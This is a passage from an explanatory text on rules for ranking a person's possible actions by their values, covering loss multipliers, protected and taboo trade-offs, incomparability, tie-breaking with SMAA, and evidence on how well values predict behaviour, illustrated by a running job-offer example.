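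The same multiplier also penalises mixed actions more on a longer list of values, because a longer list exposes more violations. Suppose someone breaks a promise to one friend to look after another. On a list with a single value for benevolence, the effects might cancel out to 0. If the list instead has caring and dependability, each with a weight of 0.2, the action might score 0.4 on one and −0.4 on the other. At *m* = 2, its total is 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08.

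### What could justify a multiplier?

One possible reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In 1992, Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used choices between gambles to estimate that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. But loss aversion concerns losses from a reference point, usually what the person already has, so it supports the second or third row of the table, where the ranking favours whatever the person is already doing. Loss aversion also describes how people react, and someone might prefer advice that corrects for it.

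Another reason is moral, since many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. This would justify a multiplier only for values that concern other people, because B's violation of achievement wrongs nobody. If the multiplier of 2 applies to benevolence alone, A's total falls to 0.00 and the order becomes C, D, B, A, with A last instead of B.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives a rough idea of the size of such a multiplier. Baron and Leshner asked 63 people questions such as how many children a vaccine could kill before they would refuse to start a programme that saves 1,000. At the start of the experiment, the average answers in different groups were between 40% and 51% of the harm prevented, roughly what one would expect if people counted harm they cause twice as much as harm they allow. The averages combine very different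 people, including some who would not cause any harm at all.

To apply this to the job offer, we have to decide whether leaving the parent is a harm or a failure to help, and none of the labelling schemes described earlier records the difference. If it is only a failure to help, the moral reason does not justify multiplying A's violation. People may also care less about the distinction when they see the options together, as they always do in a ranking. Bartels (2008) found that when participants evaluated both choices at once, their approval depended on the total harm but not on whether someone did the harm or allowed it.

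The best justification for a multiplier on losses is the person's own view. A system could ask how much self-direction they would need to gain before accepting a small violation of benevolence. Suppose they would accept a score of −0.2 on benevolence only for a gain of at least 0.4 on self-direction. If their weights are 0.3 for self-direction and 0.4 for benevolence, the gain is worth 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the loss is worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so their multiplier is 0.12 ÷ 0.08 = 1.5.

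The weights must not already reflect a person's special dislike of violations, or a multiplier would count it twice. The swings in the earlier example ran from a violation to a promotion, such as from −0.6 to 0.8 on benevolence, so someone who especially dislikes violations would give them extra points. Asking about improvements that start from zero avoids the double counting.

### Trade-offs that people refuse

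Some people would say that no gain can justify violating certain values. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) call values "protected" if they resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. Such values are usually narrower than Schwartz's. In Baron and Leshner's first experiment, for example, participants said whether any benefit could justify cutting down an old-growth forest or dumping a factory's rubbish in a river.

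Baron and Spranca argue that protected values come from rules about what one may do, and not only from concern about outcomes. In five studies, participants answered questions about several values or said what they would pay to prevent a harmful action. The more a person resisted trading a value off, the more likely they were to show five other reactions:

- They thought the amount of harm made little difference.
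- They cared about their own part in it.
- They saw a moral obligation.
- They felt angry at the idea of a trade-off.
- They denied that a trade-off was necessary.

The pattern appeared even when the experimenters couldn't tell which values participants were answering about, so it was not just a display of commitment. Lim and Baron found the same properties among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, although the values they protected differed by country.

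Action scores can miss what matters to such people. For example, one question in the 1997 studies was whether it is wrong to buy the last share on offer in a company that does something objectionable, when another buyer would otherwise take it and the purchase won't affect the price. Buying the share changes nothing for the forest or the workers, so a score based on effects would be 0, but someone who objects to taking part would still call it a violation.

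In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react when somebody else considers such a trade. They call a trade-off taboo if it sets a sacred value, such as a life, against a secular one, such as money, and tragic if it sets one sacred value against another. In one experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 either on saving a five-year-old boy or on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two equally sick boys.

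Participants rated his decision on several scales, which the researchers combined into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7. How long Robert took to decide had opposite effects in the two versions:

| | Decided quickly and easily | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo trade-off | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic trade-off | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Even when Robert saved Johnny, participants judged him more harshly if he had thought about the money for a long time. Tetlock and colleagues explain this with an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz and others, that part of having some commitments is refusing to make certain comparisons. On this view, a parent who puts a monetary value on their child has failed as a parent, whatever the figure.

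People differ on which trades are taboo. In another experiment, the researchers asked 127 students from political groups about purchases such as food, votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged by the sale of things the law keeps off the market, but libertarians hardly minded. Someone building a ranking of actions therefore can't use the same list of forbidden trades for everyone.

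These reactions matter for how a system asks its questions. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, report that people find requests to price their children or friendships morally offensive, not just difficult. Someone who sees the job offer as a choice between money and a parent may be similarly offended by a swing question or a printed exchange rate. If they see it as a conflict between two serious obligations, they may expect a careful comparison.

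### How firm are the refusals?

If a value were worth infinitely more than others, even a tiny risk to it would outweigh any benefit to the others. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that people with protected values seem to act as if this were true, but doubt that infinite worth is coherent. Baron and Leshner tested whether people literally mean that a value has infinite worth.

In one experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as deaths or extinctions. When participants had said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or not acceptable at all, they still approved it in 43% of cases if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. They approved it in 7.5% of cases if the chance was one in ten. They may have treated one in ten million as zero. But in a further experiment, people with protected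 values were also more willing to accept an action when the amount of harm was smaller, which is hard to explain by rounding small probabilities to zero.

Thinking of exceptions also led people to treat fewer values as protected. Baron and Leshner asked some participants to imagine a benefit that would justify each forbidden action. Among people who did this for half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items and didn't fall on the rest. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". But in a different experiment, where participants could choose from ten answers, including several kinds of exception, they still said in 38% of cases that they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable.

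The form of the question can reverse the relationship between people's protected values and the losses they accept. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 students three dilemmas, including one about opening a dam to save 20 species of fish but lose others downstream. Half of the students named the largest loss they would accept, and those with more protected values named smaller losses (a correlation of −0.57). The other half answered yes or no to a series of fixed losses, from 10% to 90% of the number saved. In this group, students with more protected values accepted larger losses (a correlation of 0.38).

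Bartels and Medin suggest that the first format draws attention to whether one should act at all, and the second to the balance of gains and losses. A person who values fish highly might refuse to kill any, or might want to save as many as possible. A system that used only one format could therefore give the same person a very high multiplier or none, depending on the format.

Wording also affects whether people accept taboo trade-offs. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with one when somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* gives the example of selling one's organs, which people accept more readily if they hear that it is the only way to save lives. However, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that describing outcomes as gains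 or losses in environmental scenarios didn't affect people with strong protected values, although it clearly affected those with few.

A system should therefore test a refusal before turning it into a rule, for instance by asking about a small violation, an unlikely one and a conflict with another protected value. The person may decide on a high multiplier or a floor. But the system shouldn't keep rewording the question until they give in, because their final answer would reflect the wording more than their values.

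### A fixed penalty

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, treat the discomfort of a taboo trade-off as a disadvantage that other benefits can outweigh. They add a penalty to a weighted sum whenever an option is worse than an alternative on a sacred attribute and better on a secular one. For example, the penalty applies to sacrificing lives to save money, but not to spending money to save lives.

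One study tested a model that adds a penalty for certain trades between values, using choices between Dutch health policies, such as whether to accept more patient deaths in return for lower insurance premiums. Some groups of respondents showed a significant aversion to these trades and others didn't. In one of the two experiments, the usual model without a penalty gave an estimate of how much people would pay to save a life that was about 3.5 times higher than the estimate from the model with the penalty. A system that learns weights from a person's choices could likewise mistake a dislike of certain trades for a very high weight on one value.

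The penalty is fixed, whereas the effect of a multiplier grows with the size of the sacrifice. Suppose benevolence is sacred to the person with the job offer and achievement is secular. Compared with staying (B), the other three actions all give up some benevolence for achievement, so they all incur the penalty, even D, which gives up only 0.1. If the penalty is 0.15, the totals are 0.10 for B, 0.09 for A, 0.07 for C and 0.05 for D. B rises from last to first, and A still ranks above the two compromises, C and D. It would make more sense to penalise only actions that violate the sacred value outright. Only A would then incur the penalty, and a penalty above 0.02 would put C first.

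### What an outweighed value leaves behind

The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that a duty can give way to a stronger one without disappearing. Someone may be right to break a promise if doing so helps a person in distress. Ross thought they should still feel some compunction and must make it up to the person they promised. Philosophers call this remaining compunction and obligation a moral remainder.

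This view doesn't require a multiplier, because the violation has already counted against the action. The remainder is what the person still owes after choosing it. The ranking can stay the same, but the explanation should mention the violation, since a net score of 0.24 doesn't show it. For A, the explanation might read, "Taking the job fits your priorities best overall, but it leaves your parent without your help while they recover."

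Naming the violation can also improve the ranking by prompting the person to look for a way to repair the harm. Suppose they could take the job and pay for a carer, which would raise A's benevolence score from −0.6 to −0.2 and lower its security score from −0.2 to −0.4. The new option's violation total is 0.12, compared with A's 0.26. Even at a multiplier of 2, the new option scores 0.26 overall and ranks above C.

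Bernard Williams extended the idea in the 1960s by comparing moral conflicts to conflicts between desires. Someone who discovers that two of their beliefs contradict each other has a reason to give one up, but a desire they don't act on can persist as regret. A person can therefore regret what they did to their parent and still think they chose correctly. If a system adjusts its weights after each decision, it should ask the person what they would do if they faced the same choice again. Otherwise it may mistake regret for a sign that the ranking was wrong.

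### When a commitment rules out certain reasons

Ross and Williams both assume that the person weighs the competing considerations. In Raz's account, however, a promise or a legitimate order can provide an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a judge who must decide a case on the evidence should disregard the defendant's popularity entirely, rather than give it a low weight.

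Suppose the person once promised their parent that career success would never decide whether they were there in an illness. The system should leave achievement out of this decision. The remaining three values give totals of 0.26 for D, 0.20 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.04 for A. D scores higher than C only on benevolence and security, but it comes first because its poor score on achievement no longer counts. If the system instead applied a floor on benevolence, it would exclude A but still count achievement when comparing the other actions, and C would come first.

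The explanation would also differ. It should state that, because of the promise, achievement didn't count. It shouldn't claim that care for the parent outweighed the job's career benefits, since nobody weighed them.

A value profile can't show such commitments, because they come from what a person has promised or undertaken, not from how important a value is to them. Commitments also have limits. For example, a promise about career success wouldn't stop the person from considering money if they were about to lose their home. The system therefore needs information about which reasons the commitment excludes and in what circumstances.

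## What should happen when actions tie or nearly tie?

In the weighted sum for the job offer, taking the job now (A) scores 0.24 and asking for a later start (C) scores 0.22. The ranking alone doesn't show how small this lead is or whether it is meaningful. Narrow leads and exact ties have four possible causes, each with a different remedy.

| Why there is no clear winner | Example | What would help |
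|---|---|---|
| The actions are equally good | Two trains home with the same price and arrival time | Nothing, since either will do |
| The scores are too coarse | C and D both total 0.15 if every score is rounded to the nearest 0.5 | Finer labels |
| The weights or labels are uncertain | A's lead of 0.02 over C | Better measurement or a question to the person |
| The actions can't be compared | A person who finds no rate of exchange between a career and a parent's care | A decision by the person |

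The totals alone don't show which case applies, so a system needs some other way to find out.

### Equally good or not comparable?

Philosophers distinguish equal worth from incomparability with a small-improvement test. If two options are exactly equally good, making one slightly better must put it ahead. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) applies the test to careers in corporate law and philosophy, described so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but it still doesn't seem better than the career in philosophy. The two careers were therefore not equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce presented a version of this argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

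When a person can't choose between taking a new job and staying in their current one, a system could ask whether a $1,000 signing bonus would settle the matter. The two options were about equal if it would, and not if it would make no difference.

A weighted sum with fixed weights can't represent the second answer. When two actions have equal totals, any improvement to one of them on a positively weighted value puts it ahead, so a tie can only mean that the actions are equally good.

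One objection is that people who fail the test may not know which option is better. Chang replies with the example of comparing the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. There seems to be nothing relevant you don't know, since the question is only how they taste to you. The reply is weaker for a job offer, because a person can be wrong about how the job or the parent's recovery will turn out. Hesitation about such a choice is therefore only weak evidence that the options can't be compared.

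### Vagueness or parity?

The philosopher John Broome (1997) thinks that these hard comparisons are vague in the way that "bald" is vague. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, he compares an adventurous career with a secure one and varies the secure career's pay. The secure career is better if its salary is very high and worse if its salary is very low. There may be a range of salaries in between for which there is no definite answer about which career is better.

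One view is that within this range it is false that either career is better and false that they are equal. Broome argues instead that it is neither true nor false that one is better. He relies on his "collapsing principle": if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, but not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better. Suppose a suburb is to be named after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is, the suburb should plainly be named after Exe.

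The principle is a problem for the first view at the edges of the range. Near the top, it is false that the adventurous career is better, and it seems vague whether the secure one is. But the principle then implies that the secure career is better, so this can't be vague. The first view therefore requires an exact salary at which "the secure career is better" switches from true to false, which Broome finds implausible.

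The principle is disputed. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) calls it dubious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples. *Incommensurability as vagueness* (Elson 2017) defends the vagueness view without relying on it. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) describes a model in which some comparisons are vague and others have no answer.

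Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". Her argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, using a series of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If one small step can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, Chang concludes that they are on a par. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable", like the argument that a man never becomes bald because losing one hair never makes the difference.

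Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, gives two reasons for rejecting the vagueness view. First, we can settle whether a borderline case counts as bald by deciding how to use the word, but declaring that banking is a better career than interior design doesn't settle whether it is. Second, someone might choose design over banking and later swap design for a banking job without the year-end bonus, ending up with less than they could have had at the start. The vagueness view implies that they made a mistake somewhere, but Chang thinks such a change of direction can be rational.

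On both views, the actions are not equal and more measurement won't reveal a winner, but the views differ on what the ranking system should do next. If the comparison is vague, the system can adopt one acceptable set of weights, but it should then use the same weights for later choices. If the actions are on a par, the person can commit to one of them, and Chang holds that this commitment creates a new reason in favour of that action. The system should then record the commitment as something new about the person.

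On either view, the system should remember which options the person has turned down. If they decline the job and the employer offers it again next year at a lower salary, they would want to know that the new offer is worse than the one they refused.

### How often do the basic rules tie?

Suppose two actions have independent scores on four values weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and every score on the scale is equally likely.

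| Possible scores | Equal weighted sums | Tied on the most important value | Tied on all four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 and 1 | 6.1% | 33% | 1.2% |
| −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 0.09% | 0.5% | Almost never |

With three-level labels, two actions tie on the first value in a third of all comparisons, so strict priority moves to the second. Only about one comparison in 81 ends in a tie. The weighted sum ties five times as often on the same labels because different combinations can add up to the same total. For example, an action that promotes only benevolence gets 0.4, and so does one that promotes self-direction and security. Many of these ties occur because the weights are round numbers. Slightly uneven weights would break most of them, but the order would then depend on decimals that nobody had measured.

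Floors sort the four actions into just two groups, so at least two of the six pairs always tie. For example, a floor of −0.5 on every value ties C with D and A with B.

### How much can the weights change?

Moving just 0.0125 of the weight from achievement to benevolence makes A and C equal. A scores 1.0 on achievement and −0.6 on benevolence, so its total falls by 1.6 × 0.0125 = 0.02, to 0.22. C scores 0.2 on both values, so its total stays at 0.22. If more than 0.02 of the weight moves, declining but asking again next year (D) ranks first.

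A questionnaire is unlikely to measure weights this precisely. Suppose the person's raw scores for the four values are 5, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the builder treats a score of 1 as no importance. Subtracting 1 from each score and dividing the results by their total gives the weights in the running example. Each raw score averages three answers, so changing one answer by a point changes the score by a third of a point.

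If the person rates either one achievement item a point lower or one benevolence item a point higher, C comes first. If they do both, D comes first. Two of the twelve answers for these values can therefore produce three different recommendations.

Measurement errors are often larger than the third of a point that changes the first choice. Schwartz and Cieciuch found an average reliability of 0.70, which implies a typical error of about 0.55 points if scores on a value have a standard deviation of 1 across people.

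### Which actions win under plausible weights?

Instead of relying on one set of weights, a system can try many and report how often each action comes first. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, introduced this approach, now known as stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. It gives each action three results:

- An acceptability index, which is the share of the possible weights under which the action comes first
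- Central weights, which are typical of the people who would choose it
- A confidence factor, which shows how far the result can be relied on when the action scores are uncertain

The original method finds the weights that would favour each action, without requiring anyone to state their preferences. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, an appraisal of the method's use in weighing the benefits and risks of medicines, describes weights that can take any value. That range is too broad for one person's ranking. If benevolence could have any weight from 0 to 1, with the other weights kept in proportion, declining and staying (B) would come first across 30% of the range, although it comes last for this person.

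The questionnaire can supply a narrower set of weights. Suppose each of the four raw scores could be right, a third of a point too high, or a third of a point too low, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible profiles. *SMAA-2*, a later version of the method, considers every rank as well as first place, and the same can be done here. If all the profiles are equally likely and tied actions share the places they tie for, the weighted sum ranks the actions as follows:

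| Action | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job now | 70% | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| B: decline and stay | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| C: ask for a later start | 8% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| D: decline, ask again next year | 22% | 6% | 72% | 0% |

C never ranks below second, while A ranks third or fourth in more than a quarter of the profiles. A person who mainly wants to avoid a choice that fits their values badly could reasonably prefer C, even though it ranks first less often than the other two serious options.

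These percentages depend on which profiles the builder considers plausible and how likely each one is. They are not the probability that an action is right for the person, because all 81 profiles assume that a weighted sum is the correct rule. They also leave out errors in the action scores, although the method can include those by varying the scores too.

Asking for exact weights would not help much, because the central weights for the profiles that favour A and those that favour D are so similar. They are about 0.39, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.10 for A, and about 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11 for D. Few people could tell which set describes them better, but most could answer a question about two actions.

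The person's answer can favour a third action. Suppose they say they would rather ask for a later start (C) than take the job now (A). C ranks above A in 24 of the 81 profiles, and D comes first in 18 of those 24. Weights that favour C over A put more emphasis on benevolence and less on achievement, which usually helps D even more. The system should therefore ask the person to choose between C and D instead of recommending C straight away. If they still choose C, they may especially dislike violations, which would be a reason to doubt the weighted sum.

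With longer lists of values, trying every profile takes too long. Software by van Valkenhoef estimates the percentages from random samples, and a companion package can sample only weights that meet given conditions, such as the person's answer about A and C.

### Breaking a tie

If a system must return a single order, it needs a rule for ties. The table compares four rules on two ties in the running example. A and C tie if the weights are 0.4125, 0.3, 0.1875 and 0.1, and C and D tie if the weights are 0.42, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.1.

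| Tie-breaker | A and C tied | C and D tied |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on the most important value | C | D |
| Better worst score | C | C |
| Chance | Either | Either |
| Order in the score table | A | C |

Breaking a tie with the next value works well under strict priority, because that value has not yet affected the comparison. In a weighted sum, every value has already counted, so using benevolence to break a tie counts it twice. This has the same effect as giving benevolence slightly more weight, which is harmless if the person puts it first.

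Choosing the action whose lowest score is higher takes into account how unevenly each action treats the person's values, which the sum ignores. This rule suits people who want to avoid serious violations, provided that score levels are comparable across values.

Choosing at random is fair when two actions are equally good. It is less suitable when they are hard to compare, because it hides a choice the person may want to make. The system should also save the random choice, or the recommendation could change each time the person opens the page.

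A default order is easy to overlook because many sorting programs leave tied items in the order they received them. In the table, A ranks above C only because the builder listed it first.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues deliberately leave tied posts in a default order, the platform's engagement-based ranking. Such ties are common. In the first recognition experiment, the researchers ranked about 270 posts on a single value, which allowed at most seven different totals. They tested any value that at least one post expressed. If only five posts expressed a value, the platform's order would have determined the other fifteen of the twenty posts in the feed.

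Engagement is not part of the user's value profile, yet here it can determine much of what they see. The platform's order is stable and probably reflects some of the user's interests, but a user who wants less engagement-driven content can't reduce engagement's influence. The system could instead break ties with the user's next most important value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention the possibility of including engagement as one more weight. Users could then see and change its influence, although it would also affect posts that don't tie.

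These tie-breakers work only on exact ties, so none of them applies to A's lead of 0.02. The system could treat every action within, say, 0.05 of the highest total as tied for first. A, C and D would then tie, and C would rank first because its worst score is the highest of the three. Measuring from the highest total avoids the cycles that can arise when a tolerance is applied to each pair of actions.

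For an important decision, asking the person about the trade-off that separates the leading actions is usually better than any automatic tie-breaker. For A and C, the system could ask whether the extra independence and career progress from starting now are worth leaving the parent without help during the recovery. Asking takes the person's time, so it makes little sense for minor choices, such as between two posts in a feed or two equally good trains.

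### Leaving some actions unranked

A system can also return a partial ranking, which orders two actions only when there are good enough grounds to do so. Broome describes a method from Amartya Sen that ranks one option above another only if it is better under every acceptable set of weights. Sen developed it for weighing the interests of different people, but it works the same way for one person's values.

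Applied to the 81 profiles, the method ranks C and D above B and leaves the other four pairs unranked. A is above B in 79 profiles, but the two exceptions prevent a ranking. Requiring agreement in only 95% of the profiles would also place A above B. Lowering the requirement can create cycles, but with four actions any requirement above 75% avoids them.

The person can then choose from A, C and D, since no action clearly beats any of them. Sen distinguishes an option that is at least as good as every other from one that is not worse than any other. A partial ranking often can't identify an option of the first kind, but one of the second kind is enough to justify a choice.

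A partial ranking serves the person best when there are few options, the stakes are high and the person can think about the choice. For the job offer, the system could show the three remaining actions and explain what the person would give up by choosing each. Putting A first would wrongly suggest that the profile is enough to decide between them.

Some small decisions suit a partial ranking too. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that choices such as what to do on a leisurely Sunday afternoon should leave room for whims and moods. Ranking every possible activity would be pointless even if the system could do it accurately.

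A single order is more useful than a partial ranking when the system must act without asking the person. For example, a feed must put one post first, and a household robot must choose one thing to do. A single order is also more practical for long lists, where a partial ranking could leave the person hundreds of pairs to compare. The system can still show uncertainty, for instance by marking actions whose order changes under different plausible weights and letting the person rearrange them.

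## Which rule comes closest to how people choose?

A rule based on a person's values can match their choices only if those choices depend on their values. Research on Schwartz's theory shows that choices usually do depend on values, but only moderately.

### How well do priorities predict behaviour?

Schwartz (1996), in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, reports an experiment in which 90 students in Jerusalem rated 56 values and then divided money with an unnamed member of their group. They could keep 2.5 shekels and give 2, keep 3 and give 1, or keep 2.5 and give nothing. The first choice was cooperative because students who made it gave up half a shekel so that the other student got as much as possible.

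Benevolence had the strongest positive correlation with cooperating (0.38) and power the strongest negative one (−0.37). The six values Schwartz expected to matter had a combined correlation of 0.53 with the choice, so they accounted for 28% of its variation. He considers this very respectable for predicting a single act, which normally depends on many details of the situation.

Schwartz also split the students at the median on benevolence and on power. The table shows how many in each group cooperated.

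| | Low benevolence | High benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | 43% of 14 | 87% of 30 |
| High power | 35% of 31 | 43% of 14 |

Caring about benevolence made little difference to students who also cared about power. If the effects of the two values added up, only about half of the students who valued benevolence highly and power little would have cooperated. But the groups are small, and a departure this large from adding the effects would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

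Values also helped to predict votes, though only modestly. In a survey of 769 Israeli voters, Schwartz and Marina Barnea used values to guess which of eight parties or party groups each person had supported. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing Likud, the largest party in the sample.

Security did not predict the vote, probably because voters of every party rated it unusually highly. A value can therefore matter a lot to every voter without correlating with how they vote. Correlations show whether people who differ in their values also differ in their behaviour, but a ranking rule has to capture how much a value counts in one person's decision.

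Some values predict everyday behaviour better than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, sorted the ten original values by how closely they relate to the behaviours that express them:

- **Strongly:** stimulation and tradition
- **Moderately:** hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction
- **Marginally:** security, conformity, achievement and benevolence

Three of the four values in the running example are in the last group. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide part of the relationship. Most people, including those who don't rank benevolence high, help a sick parent because others expect it. Norms may have had less influence in the money experiment, where students didn't know who their partner was.

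Personality traits also commonly have only modest correlations with behaviour. Skimina and colleagues cite a study of 200 everyday behaviours. Even among the ten behaviours most closely related to each trait, the average correlation was only 0.18 for emotional stability and 0.36 for extraversion.

In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) found that the correlation between a value and self-reported behaviour rises with the value's importance to the person, even for spending on clothes and shoes, which depends heavily on circumstances. One extra point of importance may therefore affect behaviour more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Weights proportional to the ratings would not capture this, and ValuePilot's curve, which flattens at the top, would make the error worse.

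Larger studies show that the type of value and the context both matter. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024) analysed data on 176,216 people in 78 countries. People more focused on others consistently reported more helpful and less harmful behaviour or attitudes. People more focused on themselves tended to report more of both the helpful and the harmful kinds, though the link with helpfulness varied widely between countries. Knowing that someone values achievement therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether they would leave a sick parent.

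In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, only 11 of the 19 refined values correlated most strongly with the behaviours that researchers expected them to motivate. Caring, for example, correlated more strongly with behaviours linked to a neighbouring value.

*Values, Valences, and Choice* (Feather, 1995) is the study closest to a ranking of actions. Feather gave 239 students ten scenarios, each with two actions meant to appeal to different values. The students rated how attractive each action was and then chose one. Their values were related to the attractiveness ratings, and their choices depended on both. *Values and valences* (Feather, Norman and Worsley, 1998) used a similar design for food choices, with 464 people who returned a survey from supermarkets in Adelaide. These studies support the idea that values influence how people rate actions, but they don't show how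 people combine several values into one rating.

### Why the correlations don't identify a rule

In the money experiment, strict priority predicts that students who rank benevolence above power will cooperate. A weighted sum predicts that they will cooperate if the weighted gain on benevolence exceeds the weighted loss on power. If the gain is twice the loss, the two rules make different predictions only for students who put power first but give it less than twice the weight they give benevolence.

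The combined correlation doesn't show whether each person weighs several values or follows only one, either. Six values together explained about twice as much of the variation in cooperation as benevolence did alone, but this could happen even if every student followed only their own top value. Some would cooperate out of benevolence and others out of conformity, so both values would correlate with cooperation across the group.

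A researcher could instead ask one person to choose between pairs of actions. In the running example, three questions separate the four rules from the first section:

| Rule | A or C? | B or D? | C or D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | D | C |
| Strict priority | C | B | D |
| Floor of −0.5, then weighted sum | C | D | C |
| Strict priority with a tolerance of 0.1 | C | D | D |

This works only if the researcher already knows the weights, because changing the weight of benevolence can make a weighted sum give any of these four sets of answers. A weighted sum fitted to someone's choices can therefore match them well even if the person never adds anything up.

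Better tests use choices that a rule can't explain under any weights:

| Choice | Answer | Rule it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job, stay, or start one week later, scored on benevolence and achievement as before | Start one week later | Any weighted sum of these scores |
| Slightly better care with the worst scores on everything else, or slightly worse care with the best | Slightly worse care | Strict priority for benevolence without a tolerance |
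| The worst possible harm to the parent with perfect scores elsewhere, or decline and stay | The harmful option | A floor on benevolence |
| Weekday visits, daily visits or moving in, compared in pairs | A cycle | Any rule that gives each action one fixed total |

These tests assume that the person sees the actions as the score table describes them. Someone who thinks a week's delay would help their parent a lot might choose the delay under a weighted sum too.

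The direct tests of rules described earlier mostly used other kinds of choice. Tversky's students chose between gambles, and the Dutch experiments on taboo trade-offs used health policies. Neither study measured Schwartz values. A gamble also comes with a known prize and known odds, while someone with a job offer has to judge how much leaving would hurt their parent, so people may simplify the two decisions differently. ValuePilot did use personal values, but its formula is so close to a weighted sum that its match with people's rankings is little help in judging other rules.

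There is therefore no good evidence that one of these rules best describes how people choose between their values. People may also use different rules for different decisions. In the running example, a weighted sum requires all sixteen scores, while strict priority requires only four to pick a first choice, as long as no two actions tie on benevolence. With nineteen values, the sum would require 76 scores. A person in a hurry therefore has good reason to look at only one or two values, and might weigh more of them when the stakes are high.

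For many decisions, people may not apply any rule to their values. Schwartz writes in *Understanding values* that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware of them when the options have conflicting implications for values they cherish. He suggested in 1996 that habits may be enough when there is no such conflict.

### Stated priorities and choices in everyday dilemmas

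In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared what people and language models say they value with what they choose. Their dataset, ValAct-15K, starts from 3,000 Reddit posts, mostly by people asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. Two language models each wrote ten possible actions for every post, one for each of Schwartz's ten original values. The researchers divided each post's twenty actions into five questions with four options each, giving 15,000 questions in total.

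In one post, a separated parent is upset that their ex-partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about their agreement, focus on how much the child will enjoy the day, or remind the ex-partner of the family's traditions.

The researchers recruited 55 adults born in the United States and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Participants completed a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and then answered over 100 scenario questions. The researchers compared the centred scores with how often participants chose the action for each value. The correlation was 0.41 for people and averaged 0.32 for ten language models.

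Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap", but the human figure is weak evidence about individuals. It appears to compare the participants' average questionnaire profile with their average choices, so it rests on only ten pairs of numbers. Treating the ten values as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.83. The averages also don't show who chose what, so people could follow their own priorities closely even if the group averages differ, for example because the actions written for one value were impractical.

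Some of the actions may have been better responses to the problem whatever a person's values, and there is some evidence that this affected people's choices. Averaged over the group, their choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' choices, even though individuals differed widely.

The correlation between a person's importance ratings and their choices would be below 1 even if they followed their values perfectly. If their ratings were evenly spaced and they always chose the action for the most important value on offer, the correlation would be 0.88. Each value appears in 40% of the questions, so they would choose their top value 40% of the time, their second 27% and their third 17%. They would never choose their bottom three, because every question contains at least one value they rank higher.

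The dataset also can't show whether people add up values or follow a strict priority. Each action is labeled with only one value, with no score for how strongly the action promotes that value. If every action scores 1 on its own value and 0 on the others, both rules choose the action for the most important value. To tell the rules apart, each action would need a score on all ten values, and some of those scores would have to be negative.

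### What can a gap between values and choices mean?

Poor measurement can make a close relationship look weak. If a value scale has a reliability of 0.70 and a measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.60 will appear as about 0.35. In ValAct-15K, each participant saw an action for a given value in only about 43 questions, so if they chose it a quarter of the time, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

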